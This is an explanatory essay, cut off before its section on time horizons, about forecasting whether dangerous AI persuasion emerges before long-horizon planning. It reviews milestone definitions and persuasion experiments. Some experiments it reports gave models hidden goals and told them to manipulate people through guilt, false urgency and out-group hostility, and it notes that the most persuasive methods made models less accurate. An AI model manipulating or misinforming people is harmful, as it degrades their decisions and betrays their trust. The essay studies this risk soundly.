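# Forecasting the Order in Which AI Capabilities Emerge, with Persuasion and Long-Horizon Planning as the Main Case

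## What the question asks and how to define the milestones

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) are usually about dates, such as the year in which a system will do a programmer's job or could help an amateur build a biological weapon. A smaller group of researchers forecasts which consequential capability will arrive first and how much time will pass before the next one. In the best-known case, the question is whether AI systems will become dangerously good at persuasion (changing what people believe and do) well before they are capable of long-horizon planning (making and carrying out plans that run for months).

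A capability here is something an AI system can do when a competent user prompts and equips it. Propensity is separate, and refers to how often the system does that thing unasked. A milestone is a capability at a stated level and under stated conditions, so that observers can tell whether a system has reached it. Much of the difficulty in forecasting order is writing milestones that meet this definition.

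### The basic concepts

Most of the systems discussed here are built around a large language model, a program that developers train on enormous amounts of text so that it can write, translate, summarise and answer questions. The program contains a neural network, which consists of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength, and training adjusts the weights when the model gets examples wrong. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the model over weeks or months, which gives it broad knowledge. In post-training, they refine the model for particular uses.

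Reinforcement learning is part of post-training. The model makes an attempt, a person or a program scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. This score, the training signal, may reflect what people say they prefer or come from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Part of the argument about the order in which capabilities emerge depends on which ones have a training signal that is easy to obtain in large amounts.

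On its own, a language model returns text in reply to text. Developers turn it into an AI agent by adding scaffolding, extra software that lets the model plan ahead, pursue a goal and act on a computer. Bengio and colleagues list Claude Code and ChatGPT Agent as examples.

Training of this kind produces uneven skills. In 2025 specialised systems solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level, but Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that leading systems still had trouble counting the objects in a picture and recovering from basic errors in longer tasks. They call such capabilities "jagged". How hard people find a task is therefore a poor guide to how late AI systems will learn it, so forecasters have to work out the order case by case.

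A date forecast gives the probability that something happens by a certain time, such as a 50% chance that systems reach some milestone before 2030. An order forecast gives the probability that milestones are reached in a certain sequence, often with a minimum gap between them. If T<sub>P</sub> is the date a system first reaches a persuasion milestone and T<sub>L</sub> is the date one first reaches a planning milestone, the order forecast is the probability that T<sub>L</sub> − T<sub>P</sub> is at least g, where g might be one year.

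A forecast of the order in which milestones arrive doesn't simply follow from a forecast of their dates, or vice versa. Two people may disagree by a decade about when both milestones will arrive and still agree that persuasion comes first. Suppose someone expects persuasion in 2030 and planning in 2031, with a standard deviation of four years on each date. Her forecast of the order depends on whether the same events would delay both. If a shortage of chips or money would push both dates back by about the same amount, persuasion comes first in nearly every future she considers. If the dates are independent and normally distributed, the chance that persuasion comes first is only about 57%.

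A forecaster can give one order a low probability and still think it more likely than the reverse. With a minimum gap of a year, persuasion may lead by a year or more, planning may lead by a year or more, or the two may arrive within a year of each other. A forecaster who gives the first outcome 20% may give the second even less.

### Why the order matters

In *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), Forethought, a research organisation that works on how the world might prepare for advanced AI, makes a direct case for studying order. The essay argues that early changes affect who holds power, how people think about AI and which tools exist by the time later changes arrive, so the likely order bears on what is worth doing now. It illustrates this with three hypothetical paths.

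In what Forethought calls the silent intelligence explosion, AI has modest effects on the world until a breakthrough sets off very rapid progress, for example because AI systems take over AI research. The world then suddenly faces extremely advanced, possibly rogue agents while its institutions are still much as they are today. Someone who expected this path would prepare to automate safety research, might plan for a coordinated slowdown, and would leave most other problems for later.

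In the turbocharged economy scenario, AI systems that can carry out increasingly ambitious tasks drive growth in many sectors, many people lose their jobs, and society learns by trial and error to handle agents of roughly human ability. An intelligence explosion begins only afterwards. By then AI is a far bigger political issue, so plans that depend on strong political will are more realistic. Governments may also have fallen behind private groups, and Forethought suggests contingency plans for that.

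In the third sketch, epistemics first ("epistemic" means related to knowledge and belief), AI becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and coordinate, working in the background more like infrastructure than a tool. People who use the right systems could understand their situation much better than anyone can today, and large-scale coordination might become feasible. But many people's assistants could also be misleading them. On this path, Forethought would lay the groundwork for ambitious coordination and study how the systems could go wrong.

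The persuasion-and-planning question fits this scheme fairly closely. Early dangerous persuasion is the bad version of the "epistemics first" path, while capable long-horizon agents are central to the other two. If persuasive AI arrives first, society will have to deal with the agents after its public debate has already changed, for better or worse.

Forethought adds that the order "might be pretty malleable". Funders and developers could put more money into some technologies than others, and could speed up or slow down adoption. If the silent path is likely but not inevitable, they could try to leave it by hastening changes that contribute little to superintelligence, such as tools that help people coordinate. This is a conjecture, and nobody knows how much influence they would have. The possibility still complicates forecasting, because a probability about order is partly a probability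 about what people will choose to do, and the forecast may influence the choices of those who read it.

Forethought argues that preparing only for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, is an implicit bet on something close to the silent path. Attention to earlier and smaller changes looks like a distraction if AGI matters most in the end, but Forethought says the bet needs support from some combination of two beliefs. The first is that progress towards AGI will be too fast or too abrupt for other technologies to develop and spread first. The second is that people who work on AI risk today have unusual leverage on the silent path, because few others would be paying attention.

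The essay answers the belief that AI will advance quickly by pointing out that today's systems already seem close to powering large changes and that technology rarely advances in big jumps. The newsletter edition, Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, gives adoption figures. About a billion people were using chatbots at least weekly about three years after ChatGPT launched, and smartphones, navigation apps and automatic translation each went from niche to widespread in under a decade. But a technology that takes eight years to spread will not have changed much if AGI is three years off, so the reply depends on the timelines it was supposed to set aside.

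Forethought concedes that its doubt about how much anyone can do on the silent path is a subjective judgement, and it doesn't call a focus on that path clearly wrong. Its better argument is that only people alive before the first transformation can work on that transformation, whereas later problems will have more people, and possibly a great deal of automated research, devoted to them. Forecasters can also predict nearby changes better than distant ones. These points show that "prepare for AGI" contains an assumption about order, which its supporters should state and defend, but they don't show that early changes deserve most of the effort.

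### From a list of capabilities to milestones

Forecasters who predict the order in which AI capabilities emerge usually take the capabilities' names from *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes. The paper lists nine dangerous capabilities that developers should test for: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness and self-proliferation. It separates tests of what a model can do from tests of its propensity to do harm. As a rule of thumb, it treats a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues the wrong goals.

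On this list, a model is capable of persuasion and manipulation if it is "effective at shaping people's beliefs, in dialogue and other settings", including towards falsehoods, and can "convince people to do things that they would not otherwise do, including unethical acts". It is capable of long-horizon planning if it can make "sequential plans that involve multiple steps, unfolding over long time horizons". Shevlane and colleagues add that such a model can plan within and across many domains, "sensibly adapt its plans in light of unexpected obstacles or adversaries", and do so in novel settings without relying heavily on trial and error.

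These descriptions work well as guidance for people who design tests, but not as milestones, because neither includes a human comparator or a duration. Shevlane and colleagues also accept "many interdependent steps" in place of a long horizon, so an afternoon's programming might count. Similarly, the word "effective" could apply to a good advertisement.

The persuasion entry also combines rational persuasion and manipulation, which philosophers prefer to separate. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines rational persuasion as influence through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulation as influence that exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. It also acknowledges that the distinction is hard to sustain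 in practice, giving the example of a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and, in the same session, shames the client about his body. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) makes a similar point about the selective use of facts, where there may be no clear line. If a milestone required manipulation specifically, judges would argue over each transcript. Forecasters therefore tend to define persuasion broadly enough to include manipulation, and to ask about manipulation separately.

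In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Beth Barnes (2021) came much closer to definitions that someone could check. Drawing heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman, she asked whether persuasive AI could pose a danger distinct from that of AI systems seeking power for themselves. For that purpose, she defined three persuasion milestones and one planning milestone.

The most demanding milestone is highly competent persuasion. It involves a person from a present-day industrialised society who has been told that they will talk to an AI with a simulated avatar, that it can produce fake but realistic video and images, and that it may be lying or trying to manipulate them. They can talk to it for as long as they like. The system reaches the milestone if there is about a 50% chance that the person comes away trusting it more than other sources of information and would keep choosing it over those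 sources for the next few days, unless some other system talks them out of it.

Barnes offers two versions of moderately competent persuasion. One is a companion bot, an AI persona tailored to one person, who can interact with it freely. After some months, there is about a 50% chance that the person has formed an emotional bond with the bot and wants to continue. The bot then affects the person's opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would, and whoever runs it fully controls the opinions it conveys.

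An assistant bot gains influence by being useful. It gives correct and relevant information about daily life, which the user can check, and sounds knowledgeable in general. As a result, with the same 50% probability, the user asks it questions whose answers they cannot check, expects it to know better than their friends do, lets it filter much of what they read, and becomes locked in to the product.

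Barnes's planning milestone requires AI systems that can make general plans involving different domains of action over months. Her example is a system that could automate 90% of a chief executive's job. She also requires that the systems be either widely used or superintelligent in some strategically important domain, such as hacking, persuasion or synthetic biology.

She picked this point because she thinks the outcome after it depends mostly on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. A system with superhuman strategic planning could use manipulation as one tool among several, and persuasion would no longer be important as a separate problem. The gap between her milestones is the period in which persuasive AI matters in its own right. She gave a 15% to 30% chance, depending on the persuasion milestone, that this gap would last at least a year. She also doubted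 whether the order deserved so much of her attention. She writes in a note at the top of the post that the larger risk may be a world that solves alignment in a narrow sense but still lets persuasive systems distort how people reflect on their values, a risk that does not depend on persuasion arriving first.

### What each definition decides

Each of these definitions contains choices that can move a milestone by years, most visibly the choice of human comparator. Barnes compares the companion bot with a charismatic partner and the assistant bot with a person's friends. She defines highly competent persuasion without a human comparator, using only the sources that the AI displaces. Elsewhere she treats the most charismatic people, given plenty of time and data about their target, as a lower bound on what is possible, and suggests finding out how well the best politicians do when they canvass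 in person. A system could outperform the average volunteer in an online experiment long before it outperformed these people.

The planning milestone has the same problem. Ninety per cent of a chief executive's job could mean 90 per cent of the hours, tasks or decisions, and the remaining tenth may be what the company is paying for. The "probability of about one half" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the system persuades half the population or that it has even odds of persuading any given person. Under either reading, a system that completely persuaded one person in twenty would fail the test, though it might affect a close election more than a system that passed.

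Length of contact matters because short and long persuasion may be different problems. Barnes argues that evolution should have left people hard to manipulate in brief encounters with parties they have no reason to trust, and she finds little evidence of short messages that reliably change political views. Friends and partners probably have much more influence. Other persuaders are limited by the supply of personal attention, which AI could make plentiful. El-Sayed and colleagues also see a new kind of risk in prolonged interaction, because the system can proceed in small steps that the user may not notice. Researchers can test a ten-minute conversation in an afternoon, but confirming a companion bot's effect "after some months" takes months. Evidence for the slower milestone therefore always trails the capability, and dating the milestone by when that evidence appears will place it too late.

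Choosing the medium is a less obvious part of defining the persuasion milestone. Barnes's highly competent persuader has an avatar and can show fabricated footage, so the date of the milestone depends on progress in video generation as well as in conversation. El-Sayed and colleagues limit their analysis to text, but note signs of risk from voice and realistic synthetic images. If an AI fails in a text-only experiment, that is therefore weak evidence about whether systems have reached Barnes's milestone. A success in text would be stronger evidence, since the system would have persuaded people without an avatar or fabricated footage.

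Milestones can also differ in whether they mark when a system could be built or when people use it. Barnes's probabilities for persuasion concern technical feasibility, and she treats society's response as a separate, later step. She expects companions and assistants to take several years to spread and have their effect. Her planning milestone, however, allows wide use as one of its conditions. Taken literally, her definitions compare the date a persuasive system becomes possible with a date that may include the adoption of a planning system, which favours persuasion coming first. Forethought ranks transformations of the world, which generally need adoption, so its ranking could differ from Barnes's without either being wrong. It grants that these changes build up continuously and overlap, and recommends representing them by key thresholds so that people can discuss their order.

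The definition of "possible" also needs a budget. Barnes asks whether developers could build the persuasive system with something like $100 million of effort beyond general progress in machine learning. This sensibly keeps the milestone from depending on whether any company wants the product, but it also makes the milestone hypothetical, so systems could pass it without anyone noticing because nobody spent the money. She states no such allowance for planning. Assuming an extra $100 million for persuasion but only what the market provides for planning would bias the forecast toward persuasion coming first, so a fair forecast should assume the same extra effort for both or none for either.

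A commenter on Barnes's post objected to the level of these bars, calling even moderately competent persuasion more extreme than anything they expected within five years. The commenter described a less dramatic but still dangerous world in which AI cuts the cost of censorship a hundredfold and doubles the effect of an hour of propaganda, but no one falls for a chatbot. In that world, a forecaster waiting for a companion bot would report that nothing had happened. The objection is a good one, and it points to another choice, between milestones for persuading one individual and milestones for the cost and effect of influence across a society.

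Suppose a forecaster makes none of these choices and bets that "AI will out-persuade humans before it can carry out long plans". Both halves of the bet have an easy reading that AI systems have already satisfied. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's o3 outperformed human persuaders when each exchanged messages with human targets. Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, and such tasks involve a fair number of dependent steps. Both halves also have a demanding reading, given by Barnes's definitions, which the table treats as still to come.

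| | Planning means a half-hour programming task | Planning means Barnes's months-long general plans |
|---|---|---|
| **Persuasion means beating human persuaders in a text chat** | Both have happened; the order is a matter for historians | Persuasion came first |
| **Persuasion means Barnes's highly competent persuasion** | Planning came first | Nobody knows yet |

The same sentence is true, false, unsettled or a question about the past, depending on how the milestones are defined, and only the bottom right-hand cell contains a forecast. Further evidence about AI would not help to decide between the four. Two people using different definitions could bet on opposite sides and both claim to have won.

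### How far persuasion and planning are separate

Even careful definitions leave some overlap, because persuasion over months may itself need a plan. Barnes's case for a gap between persuasion and long-horizon planning depends on the view that it mostly does not. She imagines developers training models to be persuasive in interactions lasting minutes to hours. She argues that even if the reward depended on the target's opinions several days later, this would be a much easier problem for reinforcement learning than acting in the world over days to years. Influence can last if the person trusts the system and comes back before the effect wears off, so a long series of short conversations could sustain it without a long-term plan.

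The experiments by Moore and colleagues give this view some support. A persuader had to talk a target into choosing one of three policy proposals. The persuader knew all nine relevant facts about the proposals, and the target was missing four. If the target learned all four, it would choose a proposal the persuader did not want, so the persuader had to disclose two particular facts and withhold the others. In one condition, the persuader could see what the target knew and valued. In the other, the persuader had to work this out by asking questions before deciding what to reveal.

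When the target was a program that responded only to relevant information, o3 excelled if it could see the target's state of mind but did no better than chance if it could not. Human persuaders did moderately well in both conditions. When the targets were people, o3 outperformed the human persuaders, both when the targets played an assigned role and when the experiment measured changes in their real beliefs, although the advantage was statistically significant only where o3 could see the target's views. Moore and colleagues conclude that rhetoric can persuade people even when the persuader has no plan based on a model of their minds.

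This evidence covers one model and short exchanges. The planning that o3 failed at spanned a few messages rather than months, and a newer model might manage it. The study does show that success at persuading people need not imply even modest planning skill. But it has little bearing on the companion bot. To convince someone of a particular belief that they resist, a system might have to hold back for weeks, build trust and introduce ideas in the right order, which is long-horizon planning. Shevlane and colleagues list something close to this separately as "political strategy", which combines the social modelling and planning that an actor needs to gain and exercise political influence.

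Shevlane and colleagues note that a user, or other people for hire, can sometimes supply a capability that the model lacks. A political party or propaganda ministry could plan a campaign and leave the conversations to the model. In that case, a model that could persuade but not plan would still be dangerous.

Barnes's planning milestone also overlaps with persuasion by definition, because superintelligence in persuasion is one way to meet its extra condition. If a system reaches the milestone that way, highly competent persuasion can hardly come after the milestone. Even if it reaches the milestone another way, it has presumably become a decent persuader, since it does 90% of a chief executive's work and much of that work is persuading people.

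A forecaster can reduce the overlap by choosing milestones that draw on different skills. The persuasion milestone might be a single conversation whose effect researchers measure some weeks later, and the planning milestone might be a months-long software project in which the system doesn't have to persuade anyone. Either could then plausibly come first. However, this pair leaves out the companion bot, which Barnes thought more likely to arrive early than her highly competent persuader.

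## Measuring how persuasive AI systems have become

Most of the evidence on AI persuasion comes from experiments in which a paid participant spends about ten minutes exchanging text messages with a chatbot that argues for a position. These experiments work well for comparing persuaders, but they are much less useful for judging how persuasive Barnes's companion and assistant bots would be in long, trusting relationships with their users.

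### How the standard experiment works

A participant first reads a statement, for example that the UK should raise the state pension age, and rates their agreement from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns them to a treatment group, whose members talk with a persuader, or a control group, whose members don't. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. Because random assignment makes the two groups otherwise alike on average, researchers can attribute a difference in their final ratings to the conversation.

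Persuasion studies report the difference between the treatment and control groups in percentage points. Suppose both groups start at an average of 45, and the control group finishes at 46 and the treatment group at 57. The effect is 11 points rather than 12, because people would have moved up a point without the treatment, as the control group did.

An effect of 11 points is an average change in agreement, not the percentage of participants the chatbot won over. Everyone may have moved by 11 points, or one person in nine may have gone from complete disagreement to complete agreement. A person changes sides only by crossing the midpoint, so a move from 45 to 56 turns an opponent of the policy into a supporter, but a move from 20 to 31 does not. The average also does not show whether the change lasts, whether anyone will act on it, or whether participants would have listened without being paid.

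The measured effect also depends on the control group. For one of the issues in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), control participants watched a video unrelated to politics or looked at a blank page. In other studies, the control group has a neutral chat or reads one-sided arguments. One-sided arguments are harder for a chatbot to beat, since reading them changes some minds too. Effects from different studies therefore can't be compared directly to show a trend.

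### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments of this kind. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI) and several universities had 76,977 UK adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The models ranged from small ones that anyone can download to the leading commercial systems of May 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions 41% more by chatting than by presenting a 200-word message, and the later GPT-4.5 moved them 52% more.

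Larger models were modestly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for pre-training added about 1.6 points, or 1.8 when the researchers gave models of different sizes identical post-training. Among commercial models, whose developers each do post-training differently, they found no reliable relationship between size and persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for xAI's Grok 3, both thought to be considerably larger. In a direct comparison, the March version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, a larger gain than the fitted trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

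Hackenburg and colleagues then trained models specifically to persuade. Training them to imitate the 9,000 most persuasive conversations from an earlier round made no significant difference. They also used 56,283 conversations to train a "reward model" that predicts how much a reply will change the participant's mind. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. This added 2.3 points to the open models, and raised one with 8 billion weights from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts are so similar that picking the best one helps little.

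The model's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. The researchers tested eight strategies, and telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best. This produced an effect of 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points from simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques well regarded by campaigners did worse than that simple instruction, including moral reframing, in which the persuader argues from the listener's own values.

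Personalisation added surprisingly little. The researchers gave models a participant's initial views, and in some versions their age, ideology and party as well. This added 0.4 points on average, and no method added more than one. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than its human opponent in 64.4% of the debates where the two were not equally persuasive. That figure compares a personalised AI with a person, so on its own it doesn't show how much the personal data contributed.

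Because the information strategy succeeded, Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations. The newer GPT-4o made over 25 such claims per conversation when instructed to use information, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. Across strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. The researchers also checked the accuracy of the 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive systematically made them less accurate. Some of the gain may therefore have come from misinformation, so a forecaster estimating when rational persuasion emerges can't treat the result from the most persuasive condition as a measure of rational persuasion alone.

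### Against expert human persuaders

Many comparisons between AI and people give the human side an unfair task. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, the human advocate appeared in a video of 30 to 60 seconds, while the chatbots could answer objections. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tried to give people the best possible chance. They ran four preregistered experiments, publishing their plans before collecting data, with 18,978 conversations in all. The listeners, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays research participants, did not know whether they were talking to an AI or a person. In the first three experiments, the topic was one of ten British policy questions, and the control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

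| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | Top performers in a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | Chose the issues; about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
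| 19 professional canvassers | Received the issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. All the groups except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the selected laypeople and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how they did relative to the AI.

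Barnes wanted to compare AI with exceptional people, whom averages can hide, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each persuader in the first two experiments. None of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI's. The highest, for a debater after coaching, was 9.9 points, 4.0 below the AI's. The statistical model pulls extreme scores towards the group average, since a person with a few dozen conversations may just have been lucky. Without that adjustment, three estimates were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance alone.

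The lead held on all ten issues and ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points. It was larger with listeners who started further from the AI's position and with those who knew less about the issue. Among listeners who started out opposed, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up in favour, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders. This comparison is perhaps the easiest to interpret, although a few listeners would have crossed the midpoint without any persuasion.

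For the coaching test, the researchers built a tool around the AI that had beaten the debaters. The debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions, and see how far each of their own conversations had shifted the listener. They could also see what the AI would have written in their place at any point. After coaching, they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5). The coaching lasted only eight hours, so the result doesn't rule out slower learning.

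To forecast the order in which capabilities emerge, we need to know when AI systems became this persuasive, and that depends on which models were tested. Hackenburg and colleagues list six: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.4, xAI's Grok 4.20 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They collected their data between October 2025 and May 2026. A follow-up survey in September 2026 reached listeners a median of ten months after the first two experiments, so those conversations mostly took place around November 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, and GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 also came out that year. The systems that beat the debaters were therefore most likely Claude Opus 4.1, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all available by August 2025.

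Judging by the dates, AI systems probably reached the milestone "beats elite debaters in a text chat" no later than autumn 2025.

The third experiment, with the canvassers, took place around April 2026 and used three models, presumably the newer ones. Adding the human effect to the AI's lead gives an AI effect of 12.8 points, compared with 12.9 in the first experiment and 13.8 in the second. If the third experiment did use the newer models, half a year of AI progress made no noticeable difference to this measure. The listeners differed, so this is weak evidence of a plateau. It does suggest that short text chats may soon stop revealing differences between models, regardless of what those models could do in other settings.

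### Why the AI won

The debaters wrote replies of 54 words on average and spent about 95 seconds on each. The AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. Hackenburg and colleagues suspected that this volume explained much of its lead, so they matched an AI to the debaters by delaying its messages by about 92 seconds on average and asking it for about 51 words. Models follow word limits loosely, so the researchers corrected the target every day. For example, if a model had averaged 61 words by halfway through the study, its new target would have been 41, to bring its overall average back to 51.

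Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The unconstrained AI beat the constrained one by 4.2 points, although their conversations lasted about the same number of turns.

Listeners' ratings were consistent with this. They scored the constrained AI about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned. Their ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood fell by only about half as much, and they found it more human. The constrained AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37 without the constraint. Across the human and AI groups, claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasion, though this figure is based on only a handful of group averages. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant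 difference in persuasion between people and AI.

The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, however. The coached debaters made about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies they made only four or five in total. The constrained AI made about 12 and still only tied with them. Either extra claims bring diminishing returns or good debaters get more out of each one. The experiment also changed length and speed together, so it can't separate their effects.

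Even so, the result should affect how a forecaster describes the milestone. In text, AI systems have out-persuaded experts largely because they produce text faster, as language models have for years. In the constrained test, where both wrote at human speed, the AI systems matched the experts, which is impressive but hardly superhuman. Whether to count the speed depends on the use. A campaign that runs a chatbot on a messaging app benefits fully from it, while one that sends short texts would not.

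### How often a model manipulates and how well it persuades

People may worry less about persuasion that supplies facts than about persuasion that frightens them. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how much it changes people's minds. They ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave their view of a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky investment fund, or chose between two invented health supplements.

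In each case the researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as steering the participant towards the risky fund. In one condition they told it to use manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt, false urgency and turning people against an out-group. In another they kept the goal but told it not to deceive or make things up. The control group read a set of cards with arguments favouring one side.

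A second language model then checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the first model was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it wasn't. The 8.8% figure measures the first model's propensity to manipulate, since that model had a goal but wasn't asked to manipulate.

The version told to manipulate gave more than three times as many manipulative replies as the other, yet the two changed minds about equally often. By the paper's counts, about 49% of participants who began on the other side of the policy question changed sides after talking with the manipulative version, and 46% did after talking with the other. The difference was not significant. With the cards, 31% changed sides.

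Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are correlations, and Akbulut and colleagues did not correct them for the number of comparisons. Cause and effect may also be reversed, because a model might appeal to guilt when the participant is already resisting.

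The researchers conclude that the frequency of manipulation does not consistently predict its success, but they counted tactics only in the policy conversations. Telling the model to manipulate did seem to help in the health task, where 55% of participants who had preferred the other supplement changed their minds, compared with 41% when the model had no such instructions and 46% with the cards. It may have helped by making the conversation livelier, since participants found the model repetitive and not very knowledgeable, and rated the manipulating version somewhat better.

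The tactic counts are also noisy. The model that did the counting got about 95% of clear examples right but only 57% of harder ones, where ordinary people and experts often disagreed as well. Errors of this size would make a real relationship between tactics and results harder to detect.

For forecasting, chat logs are a poor substitute for experiments on people, because a rise in manipulative language wouldn't show that a model had become better at changing minds, and a model that rarely manipulates could still be very persuasive. Location also matters, since results from India differed significantly from those in the UK or US in 22 of 24 comparisons. AI may therefore become more persuasive than humans in one country before it does in another.

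### From opinions to actions

People can change their answer on a slider without acting differently. In the policy task, Akbulut and colleagues offered participants a petition that matched their final opinion, then asked whether they would donate part of a bonus to a campaign group. About 40% of those who had talked with the AI agreed to sign the petition, compared with 34% of those who had read the cards. For donations the figures were 15% and 12%, but the difference was not significant. The gap was wider in the investment task, where about 61% staked a bonus on their chosen strategy after talking with the AI, compared with 52% after reading the cards.

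The fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations. Listeners talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The firm's team had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The researchers told the AI to explain what individual donations achieve, because earlier work had found that simply giving people a lot of information is better at changing their opinions than at getting them to take political action.

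In the first version of the paper, from June 2026, the AI raised the average donation by 17.2 pence over the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 6.4 pence. The AI was therefore about 2.7 times as effective, which news reports described as nearly three times. In the current version, the ratio is more than three. Neither ratio is very reliable, because the canvassers' effect was small and uncertain, with an interval in the first version from 0 to 12.8 pence. The AI's lead of 10.8 pence in that version, with an interval from 6.4 to 15.1, is better evidence that it was the stronger fundraiser.

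Still, the listeners were spending a one-pound bonus that they had just received. This leaves open whether an AI could talk people into a large or recurring donation, or change how they vote.

### Durability, voice and long relationships

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month and found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect on opinions remained. In their September 2026 follow-up, they report that the effects of both AI and human persuaders had decayed substantially after about ten months in the experiments with laypeople and debaters, and after about five months for the canvassers. Listeners from the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on how much they gave. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up.

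Decay on this scale would matter little to a campaign that reached voters in the final week, but it matters more for Barnes's idea of a system that keeps someone persuaded by talking to them again before the effect wears off. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or compound the change. Their participants could return for further sessions, but each session within a study covered a different issue.

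Participants in the 2025 study could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, yet they stayed for seven on average, so the common objection that participants in these experiments are paid is only partly fair. Getting people to start is probably harder. Outside a paid study, few people would spend fifteen minutes with a chatbot designed to change their mind about the pension age, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that how many people see a message often matters more than how persuasive it is.

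Both teams worked only with text. If the AI's advantage comes from the volume of information it provides, voice might reduce that advantage. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, and people speak several times faster, while an AI can't usefully speak much faster than its listener can follow. Face-to-face contact might help people further by letting them build rapport. However, Hackenburg and colleagues point to earlier research in which political videos were only slightly more persuasive than text. They also caution that an AI that is more persuasive than strangers may not be more persuasive than people the listener already knows and trusts.

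Because of these limits, none of Barnes's three persuasion milestones has been tested. Her highly competent persuader would have to succeed with people who had been warned that they might be talking to a lying AI, but the listeners in the 2026 experiments had no such warning. Some evidence suggests that labelling a message as AI-generated doesn't make it less persuasive, but a label is much milder than a warning about lies.

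Many people already use chatbots every week, some of them for political questions, so the conditions for the assistant bot exist. But a ten-minute debate can't measure how much those users have stopped checking what they read. The companion bot is even further from what these studies measured, and Akbulut and colleagues list companionship and romance among the settings their study did not cover.

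To test a companion bot directly, researchers could give it to people for several months, assign its opinions at random and measure whether the users' opinions moved toward them. They could do this with trivial opinions, but ethical rules would prevent them from using harmful ones, so the first strong evidence of a dangerous companion may come from a product people already use.

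## Measuring how long a task AI systems can plan and carry out

Researchers usually start with the time horizon to measure how long a task AI agents can plan and carry out. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote the persuasion and planning milestones described above.

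### How the time horizon works

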